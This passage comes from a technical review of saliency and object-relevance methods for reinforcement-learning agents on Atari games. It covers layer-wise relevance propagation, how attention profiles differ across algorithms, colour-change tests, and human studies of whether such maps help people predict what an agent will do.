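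A direct test of whether a trained DQN relies on objects or on the background would put the two in conflict. In Riverraid, a researcher could choose two stretches of river where the DQN would steer in opposite directions, then combine the banks from one with the enemy ships from the other. The researcher would have to do this in all four frames of the input and leave out any combination that puts a ship on land. The DQN would be relying on objects if it usually steered as it does in the stretch the ships came from, and on the background if it usually steered as it does in the stretch the banks came from.

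## Evidence from saliency totals per object during training

Adding up the saliency of all the pixels in an object's mask also gives that object a score. This method doesn't paint over objects, so it creates no unfamiliar frames, and one pixel map is enough to score any number of objects. This makes it practical to score the same frames at many points in training and see when each object starts to matter.

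The totals inherit the faults of the pixel map, such as the gradient's restriction to tiny changes in brightness.

### Dividing a Q-value among the pixels

Most of the evidence comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015. LRP starts from an output, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, and divides it among the units of the last hidden layer according to how much each contributed. It then divides each unit's portion, called its relevance, among the units that feed it, and continues down to the pixels. Every step preserves the total, so the pixels' relevance scores add up to the output:

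Σ over p of R_p = Q(s, a).

Unlike the gradient, relevance depends on the frame even in a linear model. In the basic version of LRP, a pixel of brightness x and weight w has a relevance of w·x, which is the amount it adds to the output.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to DQNs with a rule that counts only positive contributions, and Beylier and colleagues later used the same rule for Atari games:

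R_i = Σ over j of R_j · z⁺_ij / (Σ over i′ of z⁺_i′j).

Here z_ij is the activation of unit i multiplied by the weight from unit i to unit j, and z⁺ is z with negative values set to zero. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 6 receives contributions of 4, 2 and −3 from three inputs. The first two inputs get relevance of 4 and 2, and the third gets none.

These maps therefore have no valence, and a ghost that lowers the Q-value through negative weights may get no relevance at all.

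A black pixel has a brightness of 0 and contributes nothing, so the rule would give the whole background of Breakout a relevance of zero. For the first layer, both groups instead divide each unit's relevance among its pixels in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the pixels' brightness. Each first-layer unit covers 8 × 8 pixels, so some of the relevance due to a ball ends up on the black pixels beside it.

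### A DQN learns to play Breakout

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six DQNs on Breakout and saved each network 200 times, once per epoch of 100,000 updates. They recorded a game played by a fully trained network, then computed relevance maps of the same frames for every saved network. Each object's score was

r = (share of the frame's relevance on the object) / (share of the frame's area it covers).

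A ball scores 20 if it covers 0.1% of the frame and has 2% of the relevance. An average patch of the frame scores 1.

The ball's relevance score rose first, and the paddle's rose a few epochs later. The score for the tunnel at the side of the wall began to rise after about 40 epochs and levelled off at around 80. The ball and paddle had high scores before the networks could play well. Lapuschkin and colleagues infer that the convolutional layers learn to detect moving objects before the later layers learn what to do about them.

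The network's design affected this sequence. With the 2013 DQN's two convolutional layers, the ball and paddle became relevant about five epochs later than in the larger network, but the tunnel eventually became more relevant than it did there. A network with three convolutional layers and no hidden layer between them and the output responded to the ball and paddle very early, but the tunnel never became relevant, and the network played below human level.

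The tunnel complicates the claim that objects matter most, because it is a gap. Lapuschkin and colleagues define it as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, which an object map can't score. If the tunnel's relevance is genuine, the Q-value depended on an empty part of the screen. However, a column of bricks is narrower than a first-layer filter, so some of that relevance may have spilled over from the bricks and wall beside the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues also didn't move the tunnel to see whether the relevance followed it. Atrey and colleagues ran that test on A2C agents, which failed it.

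Gradient maps of the same six networks differed, with more saliency around the ball than on it and none on the tunnel. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that the gradient peaks where a ball would change the Q-value most steeply, which is usually not where the ball is. The conclusion that a DQN gradually discovers the tunnel therefore depends on using LRP.

The evidence from saliency totals also concerns the network's Q-values more than its choice of action. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, divided by the highest. For a fully trained network, this was close to zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the paddle had to move. In all other frames, the relevance map divides up a Q-value that is almost the same for every action.

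In another game, Video Pinball, the maps match the agent's behaviour. Relevance on the flippers disappeared during training, and the DQN didn't use them. It steered the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty.

### Saliency and human gaze

These maps can be checked against eye-tracking data from human players. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the blur maps of PPO agents with the gaze of expert players in six Atari games. Agents get into situations that experts avoid, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate network to predict where an expert would look in any frame. An earlier paper, *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019), reports that maps from PPO agents with a built-in attention layer matched recorded human gaze better than chance.

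In Guo and colleagues' study, the correlation between the agents' saliency and predicted human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterwards. For comparison, the gaze predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with real gaze. Saliency became more like human gaze as the agents' scores rose, and the average correlation between this similarity and the scores was 0.81. That correlation is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

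They also tested ready-made agents trained with DQN, C51, Rainbow, A2C and two evolutionary algorithms. Agents with higher scores tended to have more human-like maps, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games. This comparison avoids the problem of a shared trend over time, but it includes only a few algorithms, with three to five agents each.

An agent can make a bad decision even when its saliency map resembles human gaze. Guo and colleagues collected frames from just before the PPO agents lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, saliency was less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, and the maps often didn't highlight an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, saliency was more like human gaze in the frames before a lost life. In one example, the map highlights both Pac-Man and a ghost, but the agent still runs into the ghost.

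The discount factor γ changed which objects were salient. In Breakout, saliency fell mainly on the ball when γ was 0.9, and on the display of remaining lives when γ was 0.9999. With the usual 0.99, it fell on both. The ranking of objects by saliency can therefore depend on a training setting, even for the same game and algorithm.

### Attention profiles of four algorithms

Beylier and colleagues turned the adding-up of relevance into a general measure, which they call a hierarchical attention profile. LRP first divides the output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer. The program keeps the most relevant units, enough to cover 90% of the total, and runs LRP again from each of them down to the pixels. In simplified form, the score of an object o is

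h(o) = average over frames of Σ over k of R_k · R_k(o),

where R_k is the relevance of hidden unit k to the output, and R_k(o) is the relevance on object o when LRP starts from unit k. The object's saliency share is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all the listed objects.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four games. The algorithms were A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. All four used the same convolutional layers and hidden layer size.

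| Game | Objects in the profile |
|---|---|
| Breakout | ball, paddle, bricks, score |
| Pong | ball, both paddles, both scores |
| Space Invaders | player's ship, shields, shots, aliens, score |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Pac-Man, ghosts, fruit, lives, score |

The Ms. Pac-Man list leaves out pellets and walls. Pellets make up most of an object map of that game, so the profiles can't be compared with Sundar's maps.

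Beylier and colleagues scored every agent in a game on the same 50 frames, which came from A2C agents at the start and end of their training. Because the frames stay fixed, any change in an agent's profile must come from its weights. This partly addresses the concern behind parameter-randomisation checks, that saliency maps may not depend on the weights. However, a DQN's profile describes its response to situations that other agents reached. When they repeated the analysis in Breakout with newly generated frames, the final profiles were similar, although the shares of the ball and the bricks differed at some points in the training of the DQN and QR-DQN agents.

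The four algorithms produced clearly different profiles in every game. Separation between the groups, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. However, the algorithms also differed in settings such as the learning rate and, for PPO, the discount factor. Beylier and colleagues count these settings as part of the algorithm, so the differences in profiles may not come from the learning rules alone.

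### The bricks in Breakout

Early in training on Breakout, saliency moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle for all four algorithms, before the agents' scores improved much. Later, it moved back to the bricks in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed low there in the other two.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play. These are approximate values:

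| Algorithm | Score in the normal game | Bricks' saliency share | Change in score with recoloured bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −100% |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −100% |
| A2C | 400 | 20% | about 0 |
| PPO | 400 | 20% | about 0 |

As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent. QR-DQN, A2C and PPO scored about the same in the normal game, so a difference in skill doesn't explain why only QR-DQN failed.

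The most likely cause is the replay buffer, a store of past frames, actions and rewards. DQN and QR-DQN train on random samples from it, so one event can affect many updates, while A2C and PPO train only on recent play. Beylier and colleagues suspected that reusing old events makes the network depend on particular patterns of bricks, so they trained new agents with buffers holding between 100 and a million steps.

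With the larger buffers, the DQN's saliency share for bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQNs with small buffers also performed better when the bricks were recoloured. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so buffer size doesn't fully explain it. Each result averages only three agents. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found something similar in their DQNs, where larger buffers led to more relevance on the tunnel, but later in training.

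The buffer experiment also suggests that the difference between 60% and 20% is not due only to the kind of output. A DQN outputs Q-values, which should depend on how many bricks are left to hit, while A2C and PPO also output action probabilities, which need not. The DQNs with small buffers output Q-values like the other DQNs, but their share for bricks was still low.

Beylier and colleagues repeated the Breakout analysis with five agents per algorithm and three other kinds of saliency map: the gradient, blur perturbation, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the frame. Bricks had a high share of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents under all three methods. SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share in the PPO and A2C agents, perhaps because its blurrier maps spread saliency from nearby objects onto the bricks. The exact percentages varied between methods,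 so the contrast between algorithms is more reliable than the 60% figure.

These three methods measured effects on the last hidden layer, not the output. Their agreement shows that DQN hidden units respond strongly to bricks, but it is not independent evidence that the Q-values do. Recolouring the bricks provides that evidence, because an agent's score can collapse only if its actions change.

### What the recoloured bricks show

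Recolouring the bricks changes only their shade in the network's input, because the network receives grey frames. The bricks keep their shape, position and function, so an agent that recognised them as things to hit would have little reason to play differently. The collapse in the DQNs' performance therefore shows that they relied on how the bricks looked, and is evidence against their having a general concept of a brick.

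The A2C and PPO agents may have made little use of the bricks, as their profiles suggest, or they may have detected them in a way that didn't depend on shade. Removing or rearranging the bricks would help distinguish these explanations.

The collapse also doesn't mean the DQNs used the bricks to decide where to move the paddle. Suppose the Q-values are 10.0 for left and 9.9 for right, and the bricks add several points to both because breaking them earns future reward. If a new shade lowers left by 3.0 and right by 2.8, the values become 7.0 and 7.1, and the paddle moves the wrong way. The bricks mainly affected the value of the state, but a slightly uneven error changed the choice. Since a trained DQN's Q-values are usually close together in Breakout, this could happen often.

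This experiment compares objects with background better than most do, because the control changed a similar number of pixels. It supports Sundar's claim for DQNs in one game. But the wall above the bricks in Breakout never changes and gives the agent no useful information. A background that the agent needs for steering, such as the banks in Riverraid, would be a harder test. The control also suggests that the look of the score display didn't matter to these DQNs, although changing the colour of the digits isn't the same as changing the number.

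In the HackAtari experiments, however, a DQN kept its score when Blüml and colleagues recoloured all the bricks. The new bricks may have been closer in greyscale to the old ones, or the agents may have differed in their replay buffers or length of training. Testing the same DQNs on a range of shades would show how general the weakness is.

### Two balls in Pong

To see how rewards affect the profile, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on them. Two versions have a second ball. In one, the second ball has no effect on the reward. In the other, the agent gains a point for hitting it and loses one for missing it.

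The first ball had the larger saliency share when the second ball earned no points, but the second ball had the larger share when hitting it earned points. Twenty trained agents from each version then played 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both, and they usually went for the ball with the larger share. Agents trained with the worthless second ball still hit it in some trials, which fits the saliency that remained on it.

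This is good evidence that a saliency share can predict behaviour, at least for two similar objects and agents trained with A2C. Beylier and colleagues also swapped the balls' colours, and the pattern stayed the same. That control is weaker than it seems, because the pale grey and bright yellow become almost the same shade when the program converts the frame to greyscale.

### Shares that leave out the background

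The shares in the Atari study cover only the listed objects. In Breakout, the shares for the ball, paddle, bricks and score add up to 100% however much saliency lies elsewhere. If these objects together had 10% of a frame's saliency and the bricks alone had 6%, the bricks' share in the profile would be 60%. The profiles can show that one agent's saliency is more concentrated on bricks than another's, but not that objects have more saliency than the background.

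Beylier and colleagues included the background in one check, on the A2C agents that played their versions of Pong. The gradient, SmoothGrad and blur perturbation put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. LRP put the largest share on objects, which they give as a reason for choosing it. That choice is reasonable for comparing objects with one another, but maps from a method chosen because it highlights objects can't be evidence that objects matter most.

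The background's large share of the saliency doesn't settle the question either, because the background covers much more of the frame than the objects do. If objects covered 5% of the frame and had 40% of the saliency, an average object pixel would still have about 13 times the saliency of an average background pixel.

Size distorts comparisons between objects in the same way. Suppose the bricks cover 1,000 pixels and have a 60% share of saliency, while the ball covers 4 pixels and has 10%. The average ball pixel then has about 40 times as much saliency as the average brick pixel. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong, the ball's share was larger even before training. Lapuschkin and colleagues' score avoids much of this problem because it divides by area and measures against the whole frame. Object size also can't explain the contrast between algorithms in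 Breakout, because all the agents were scored on the same frames.

More recent work on robots includes the background from the start. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, score robot policies that act on images and language by the share of the whole image's gradient that falls on the object the robot has to handle. They also compare the effect of masking that object with the effect of masking background areas of about the same size. In one policy, masking the object changed a late hidden layer about 1.8 times as much as the stronger of two such controls did. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a DQN's Q-values.

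## Evidence from human studies

The Carnegie Mellon group tested object maps on people once, in a pilot study that Iyer and colleagues ran with 40 participants from the University of Pittsburgh. Sundar reports the same study in the thesis. The participants watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man and did two tasks: matching object maps to clips and predicting the agent's next move.

The paper describes the agent as an object-sensitive double DQN, whose input includes object channels, while the thesis describes it as a trained DQN. If the paper is right, the agent in the study may rely on objects more than an ordinary DQN does.

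### Matching maps to clips

In each matching trial, participants twice watched a five-second clip that ended just after an important move, such as a turn at a junction. They then saw three object maps, from before, during and after the decision, and judged whether the maps belonged to the clip. Ten of the 20 trials used the clip's own maps. The other ten used maps from a clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants couldn't judge by location alone.

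Average accuracy was 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 14.0 points and a standard error of about 2.2 points. Guessing would give 50%, so people clearly did better than chance, but they still got almost four trials in ten wrong. They improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

Iyer and colleagues also scored each trial by the share of participants who answered "match". The area under the ROC curve for these scores was 0.81, which means that a randomly chosen matching trial has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching trial about 81% of the time. This pooled result looks better than 61% because averaging 40 answers cancels out many individual mistakes, which doesn't help someone reading a map alone.

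Two of the paper's p-values don't match their t statistics, and the thesis repeats both errors. For the improvement with practice, the paper reports t(39) = 3.10 and p = 0.04, but the two-sided p-value for that statistic is about 0.004, so a zero is probably missing. People also answered "match" more often when the maps did match, for which the paper reports t(18) = 2.91 and p < 0.001, but the correct p-value is about 0.009. The 18 degrees of freedom suggest that this test compared two sets of ten trials, rather than comparing each of the 40 people's answers across the two conditions. Both results remain significant at the 5% level with the corrected p-values.

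The task doesn't show that people understood the scores. An object map shows where the pellets and ghosts are, so a participant could compare that layout with the clip and ignore the shading. The same strategy would have been possible if the shades were random. Iyer and colleagues reasonably claim only that people must be able to link a map to its scene before they can use it as an explanation.

### Predicting the next move

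In the prediction task, each clip stopped just before an important move. Half the participants saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw the object maps of those three frames. All participants predicted which way Pac-Man would go, circled the parts of the picture they thought had influenced the move, and explained their answer. Each person did two practice trials and then ten real ones.

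The group with object maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. If the paper's "±" figures of 12.8 and 10.4 points are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +9 points, so the maps could have helped a fair amount or done some harm.

Iyer and colleagues conclude that maps and screenshots were "equally helpful". The study doesn't support this, because a wide interval around zero isn't evidence that the two were equally helpful. No group saw the clip alone, so it is also possible that neither helped.

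The maps may have contained a clue to the answer. The last of the three frames was the decision point, so if Iyer and colleagues used their usual formula, the map for that frame explained the move that participants had to predict. When the agent was about to go down, for example, the map showed which objects raised the Q-value of going down. Showing a map for each action's Q-value would avoid this problem.

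Results varied a lot between trials (F(9, 342) = 11.18, p < 0.001), and so did the gap between the two groups (F(9, 342) = 2.72, p = 0.005). The screenshot group did better in trial 2 (p = 0.027), and the map group did better in trials 3 (p = 0.007) and 9 (p = 0.025). But Iyer and colleagues compared the groups in ten separate trials, so a strict correction would require p < 0.005, and none of these three differences meets that threshold. The maps probably helped more in some situations than in others, but the pilot data aren't enough to identify which ones reliably.

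Trial 9 is the paper's main example. Pac-Man was heading down and could continue or turn left toward a cherry, one of the game's bonus fruits. She continued down. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that she would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Of those who saw object maps, 60% correctly predicted that she would keep going down, and they mostly circled the dark pellets below her.

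The map seems to have stopped some people from assuming that the agent had the same goal they would have had. This is the best evidence in the pilot that object maps can be useful. Iyer and colleagues also write that Pac-Man went down "for the dots", but they didn't test this. The dots may have raised the Q-value of turning left just as much as that of going down. Removing them and checking whether the agent still went down would have tested the explanation as well as the prediction.

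Iyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps gave no overall advantage:

- The participants may have had too little training with the maps. This is plausible, since their accuracy rose during the matching task.
- Testing people in groups, with a projector and paper answer sheets, may have held them back.
- The screenshots showed the walls and what each object was, while the maps showed valence but made objects harder to identify. The map group had seen the walls in the clip, but had to remember them.
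- Maps may help only when the agent does something a person wouldn't expect, and many of the trials may not have been of that kind.

They had also planned to measure whether people's explanations agreed with the maps. Apart from the description of trial 9, neither the paper nor the thesis reports the results.

### The missing pixel maps

No participant saw a pixel map in either task, so the pilot can't show that object maps are easier to read than pixel maps. Iyer and colleagues base that comparison on "visual inspection" of an example frame. Sundar calls object maps "much more human interpretable" than the alternatives, but adds that they are still hard for people to analyse frame by frame.

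The obvious remedy would have been to add a group with gradient maps, though 20 people per group is rather few. Given the spread of scores in the pilot, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability would take about 90 people per group.

Another group of participants should see maps of small patches scored by the same removal formula, to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of using objects.

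### Object saliency and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested a form of object saliency on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. The researchers wrote a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four quadrants at each decision point. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage.

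The agent wasn't a DQN, but it also chose the action with the highest Q-value. It trained with SARSA, a method that learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploratory moves. The game had six types of reward, and a separate network estimated the future reward of each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ over c of Q_c(s, a).

Reward decomposition splits an action's value into parts, here six, and a bar chart of the parts shows the trade-off behind a choice. For instance, an attack might be worth 80 points for destroying an enemy fort and −30 for damage to allies, for a total of 50.

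To make the saliency maps, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object at a time and recorded the change in each Q_c. They removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy, made a large object small, swapped a city for a fort, or altered an object's health by 30%. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024), which reanalyses data from this study, also describes the maps as the result of altering game objects. Unlike the Carnegie Mellon maps, these showed the size of each change but not its sign.

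One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target and then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. This order kept the explanation from revealing the answer, which the maps in the Pittsburgh pilot might have done. At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

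| Comparison of written descriptions | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | F(1, 59) = 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | F(1, 122) = 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | F(1, 122) = 3.00 | 0.086 |

Only the group given both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than the control group. The evidence that saliency maps help is weak, and it comes from a comparison that includes people who also had reward bars, so any benefit may depend on having both.

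The reward bars helped people notice some subtle points. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, realised that the agent predicted penalties for attacking its allies even when it was not going to attack them, a fault left over from its random moves in training. Anderson and colleagues credit saliency maps with helping people see that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

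The explanations had no consistent effect on predictions, and people didn't get better with practice. At four decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any help. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat random guessing.

At three decision points, the group with both saliency maps and bars had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. The group with both was probably overloaded. Its extra time was more than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars added together, and its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. With six reward types, four possible targets and five kinds of change, a single decision could have 120 saliency maps.

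The tutorial may not have helped, because it compared the maps to where the AI's "eyeballs" fall. A bright tank on a map means that removing the tank would change an estimate of future reward. Someone who thinks the agent is looking at the tank may not see how to use that information.

Anderson and colleagues scored objects instead of single pixels to make the maps easier to interpret. Like Iyer and colleagues, they didn't test whether this worked.

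### A planted clue in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether people could use blur maps, which score patches of the frame, to spot an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Breakout frame that showed which move an expert agent would make. One agent learned to copy the expert from these frames. A control agent was trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. Both agents used the same kind of network as the A3C agents but learned by imitation.

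Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, which seemed to play almost identically, and then watched them again with blur maps. After each viewing, they chose the agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with blur maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. When asked what the agent with useful hints relied on, 67.7% of participants said the ball before they saw the maps, and the same percentage said the hint pixels afterwards.

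Everyone in the study saw the videos in the same order, so some people may have changed their minds because they had a second look or because the maps made them suspect that something was wrong. Greydanus and colleagues don't report a significance test. But they knew which information the agent had learned to use, which is rare in studies of saliency maps, so they could check whether people's answers were correct.

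The result also shows that people can read a saliency map that isn't divided into objects, at least when the important region is a bright spot far from everything else. An object map would have shown the hint pixels only if the detector had counted them as an object. Hand-made templates for Breakout would probably include the ball, paddle and bricks, but not the hints.

### Chess players and the object score

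Puri and colleagues compared three saliency formulas by asking 40 chess players to solve 15 puzzles. The players had Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. For each puzzle, they saw either the plain board or the board with a saliency map for the move chosen by Stockfish. The researchers made every map by removing one piece at a time, so the maps all scored whole objects and differed only in the formula.

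| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Formula of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Object score of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

With maps from the object score, players solved less than half as many puzzles as with no map, and they took longer. Puri and colleagues write that these maps were "marginally better" than none, which contradicts their table. Swapping the table's last two rows wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because both figures are below the 56.67% solved with no map. Puri and colleagues also don't report the spread of the results or how many answers each percentage represents.

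If the table is right, dividing a map into objects is not enough to make it helpful. The SARFA maps used the same pieces and did help. The difference is probably that the object score also marks pieces that affect only the value of the position, which could easily distract someone looking for one winning move.

People can solve a puzzle without understanding the agent, because a saliency map of the correct move works as a hint. The study also used Stockfish, which isn't a DQN. Still, it seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing how the object score and other formulas affect people, and the object score came last.

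### Maps combined with summaries of behaviour

A saliency map explains one decision, but people often want to know how an agent plays in general. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, combined saliency maps with short summaries of DQNs playing Pac-Man. One kind of summary showed scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that uses Q-values to find situations where the choice of action is important. The other kind showed situations that the agent was likely to meet. Each participant saw one kind of summary, with or without pixel maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation.

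Participants then compared pairs of agents to decide which performed better, and described individual agents' strategies. Those who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries did better on both tasks. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although there was some evidence that the maps helped people identify which information an agent used.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which did improve people's understanding substantially. The paper suggests that saliency maps show which features matter but leave people to work out how those features affect the decision. That is hard without training. Object maps partly solve this problem because they show valence. But Huber and colleagues used pixel maps, so their study doesn't show whether valence would have helped.

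No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared people's understanding of object maps and pixel maps for the same agent. Zuo and colleagues showed 63 people nine frames from three games played by PPO agents, with the agent's action and a map from their VisionMask method. More than 89% of the participants said that the maps helped them understand the agents' decisions. However, they saw no other kind of map, and the study didn't test their understanding.

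### Turning object scores into sentences

Sundar's thesis also converts object maps into sentences for people without training. This is easier with objects than with pixels, because objects have names, such as "pellet", that a program can put in a sentence, while a patch of bright pixels has none.

The program considers the objects within 70 pixels of Pac-Man and sorts them into eight directions. It uses each object's score in the current frame and the change in that score after the move, which Sundar calls reward saliency. It adds up the scores in each direction and picks the directions with the most and least support for the move, along with the objects that support and oppose it most. It then searches the maze for the shortest path to each chosen object before and after the move, to determine whether Pac-Man is getting closer to it. Finally, the program inserts the results into fixed sentences.

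In one example, Pac-Man could go up, right or down, and the agent's action was "downright", the joystick's diagonal between down and right. According to the program's output, a pellet to the right "strongly supported" this action, and Pac-Man was moving towards that pellet while, in aggregate, a pellet below attracted Pac-Man.

The sentences are easy to read, but the example gives two different directions without explaining how they fit together. An untrained reader wouldn't know that the first comes from the change in the scores and the second from the scores themselves.

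The word "strongly" is also part of the template. The program uses it for whichever object has the most supportive change in score, however small that change is. With γ = 0.99, moving from five steps to four steps away from a pellet raises the pellet's contribution to an accurate Q-value from about 0.95 to 0.96. If that were the largest change in the frame, the program would still describe the pellet as strongly supporting the move.

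Sundar intended the sentences partly to check that object maps can give a consistent description of the agent's behaviour. The thesis includes two examples, but no figure for how often the sentences were consistent and no test of them on people.

Template text did poorly in a later experiment with other agents. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) compared explanations from its own method, which uses a language model, with template text, a simpler type of explanation, and no explanation. Participants predicted an agent's next action, read any explanation they were given, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the new method. Template text can therefore be readable without being useful, though Sundar's templates are different and might do better.

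### Convincing maps that may be wrong

A neat object map can persuade people that they understand an agent even if the map's scores are wrong, because the clean outlines come from the detector, not the network. People also tend to make up their own explanations. If a pellet is dark on the map and Pac-Man moves towards it, it seems obvious that the agent wanted the pellet. Atrey and colleagues warn that explanations drawn from saliency maps are often subjective and impossible to refute. Their examples came from researchers, who should be harder to mislead than the public.

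Zuo and colleagues asked people whether a map was helpful, but this can't distinguish a faithful map from one that is only convincing. Most viewers would probably have found the saliency maps of the Pong agents described earlier helpful, even though those maps didn't show how much the agents depended on the opponent's paddle.

The chess results suggest that a misleading map can be worse than no map. The players could have ignored the maps and solved the puzzles as usual, but they did much worse with the object score than with a plain board. They apparently trusted the highlighting enough to look for the wrong moves.

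Researchers could measure the risk by showing some participants real object maps and others the same maps with the scores shuffled among the objects. Both versions would have equally clean outlines, but the shuffled shades wouldn't show which object had which effect. If participants found both versions equally helpful, their ratings would reflect the look of the map. If they also predicted the agent's moves equally well with both, the scores wouldn't be helping them.

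Another good test would be to repeat the hint-pixel experiment with a DQN and show object maps, gradient maps and blur maps to different groups. Researchers would know what the agent relied on, so they could count how many people in each group identified it. They should include an object map whose detector ignores the hint pixels. That map would show only the ball, paddle and bricks, which might make people more confident that the agent was following the ball.
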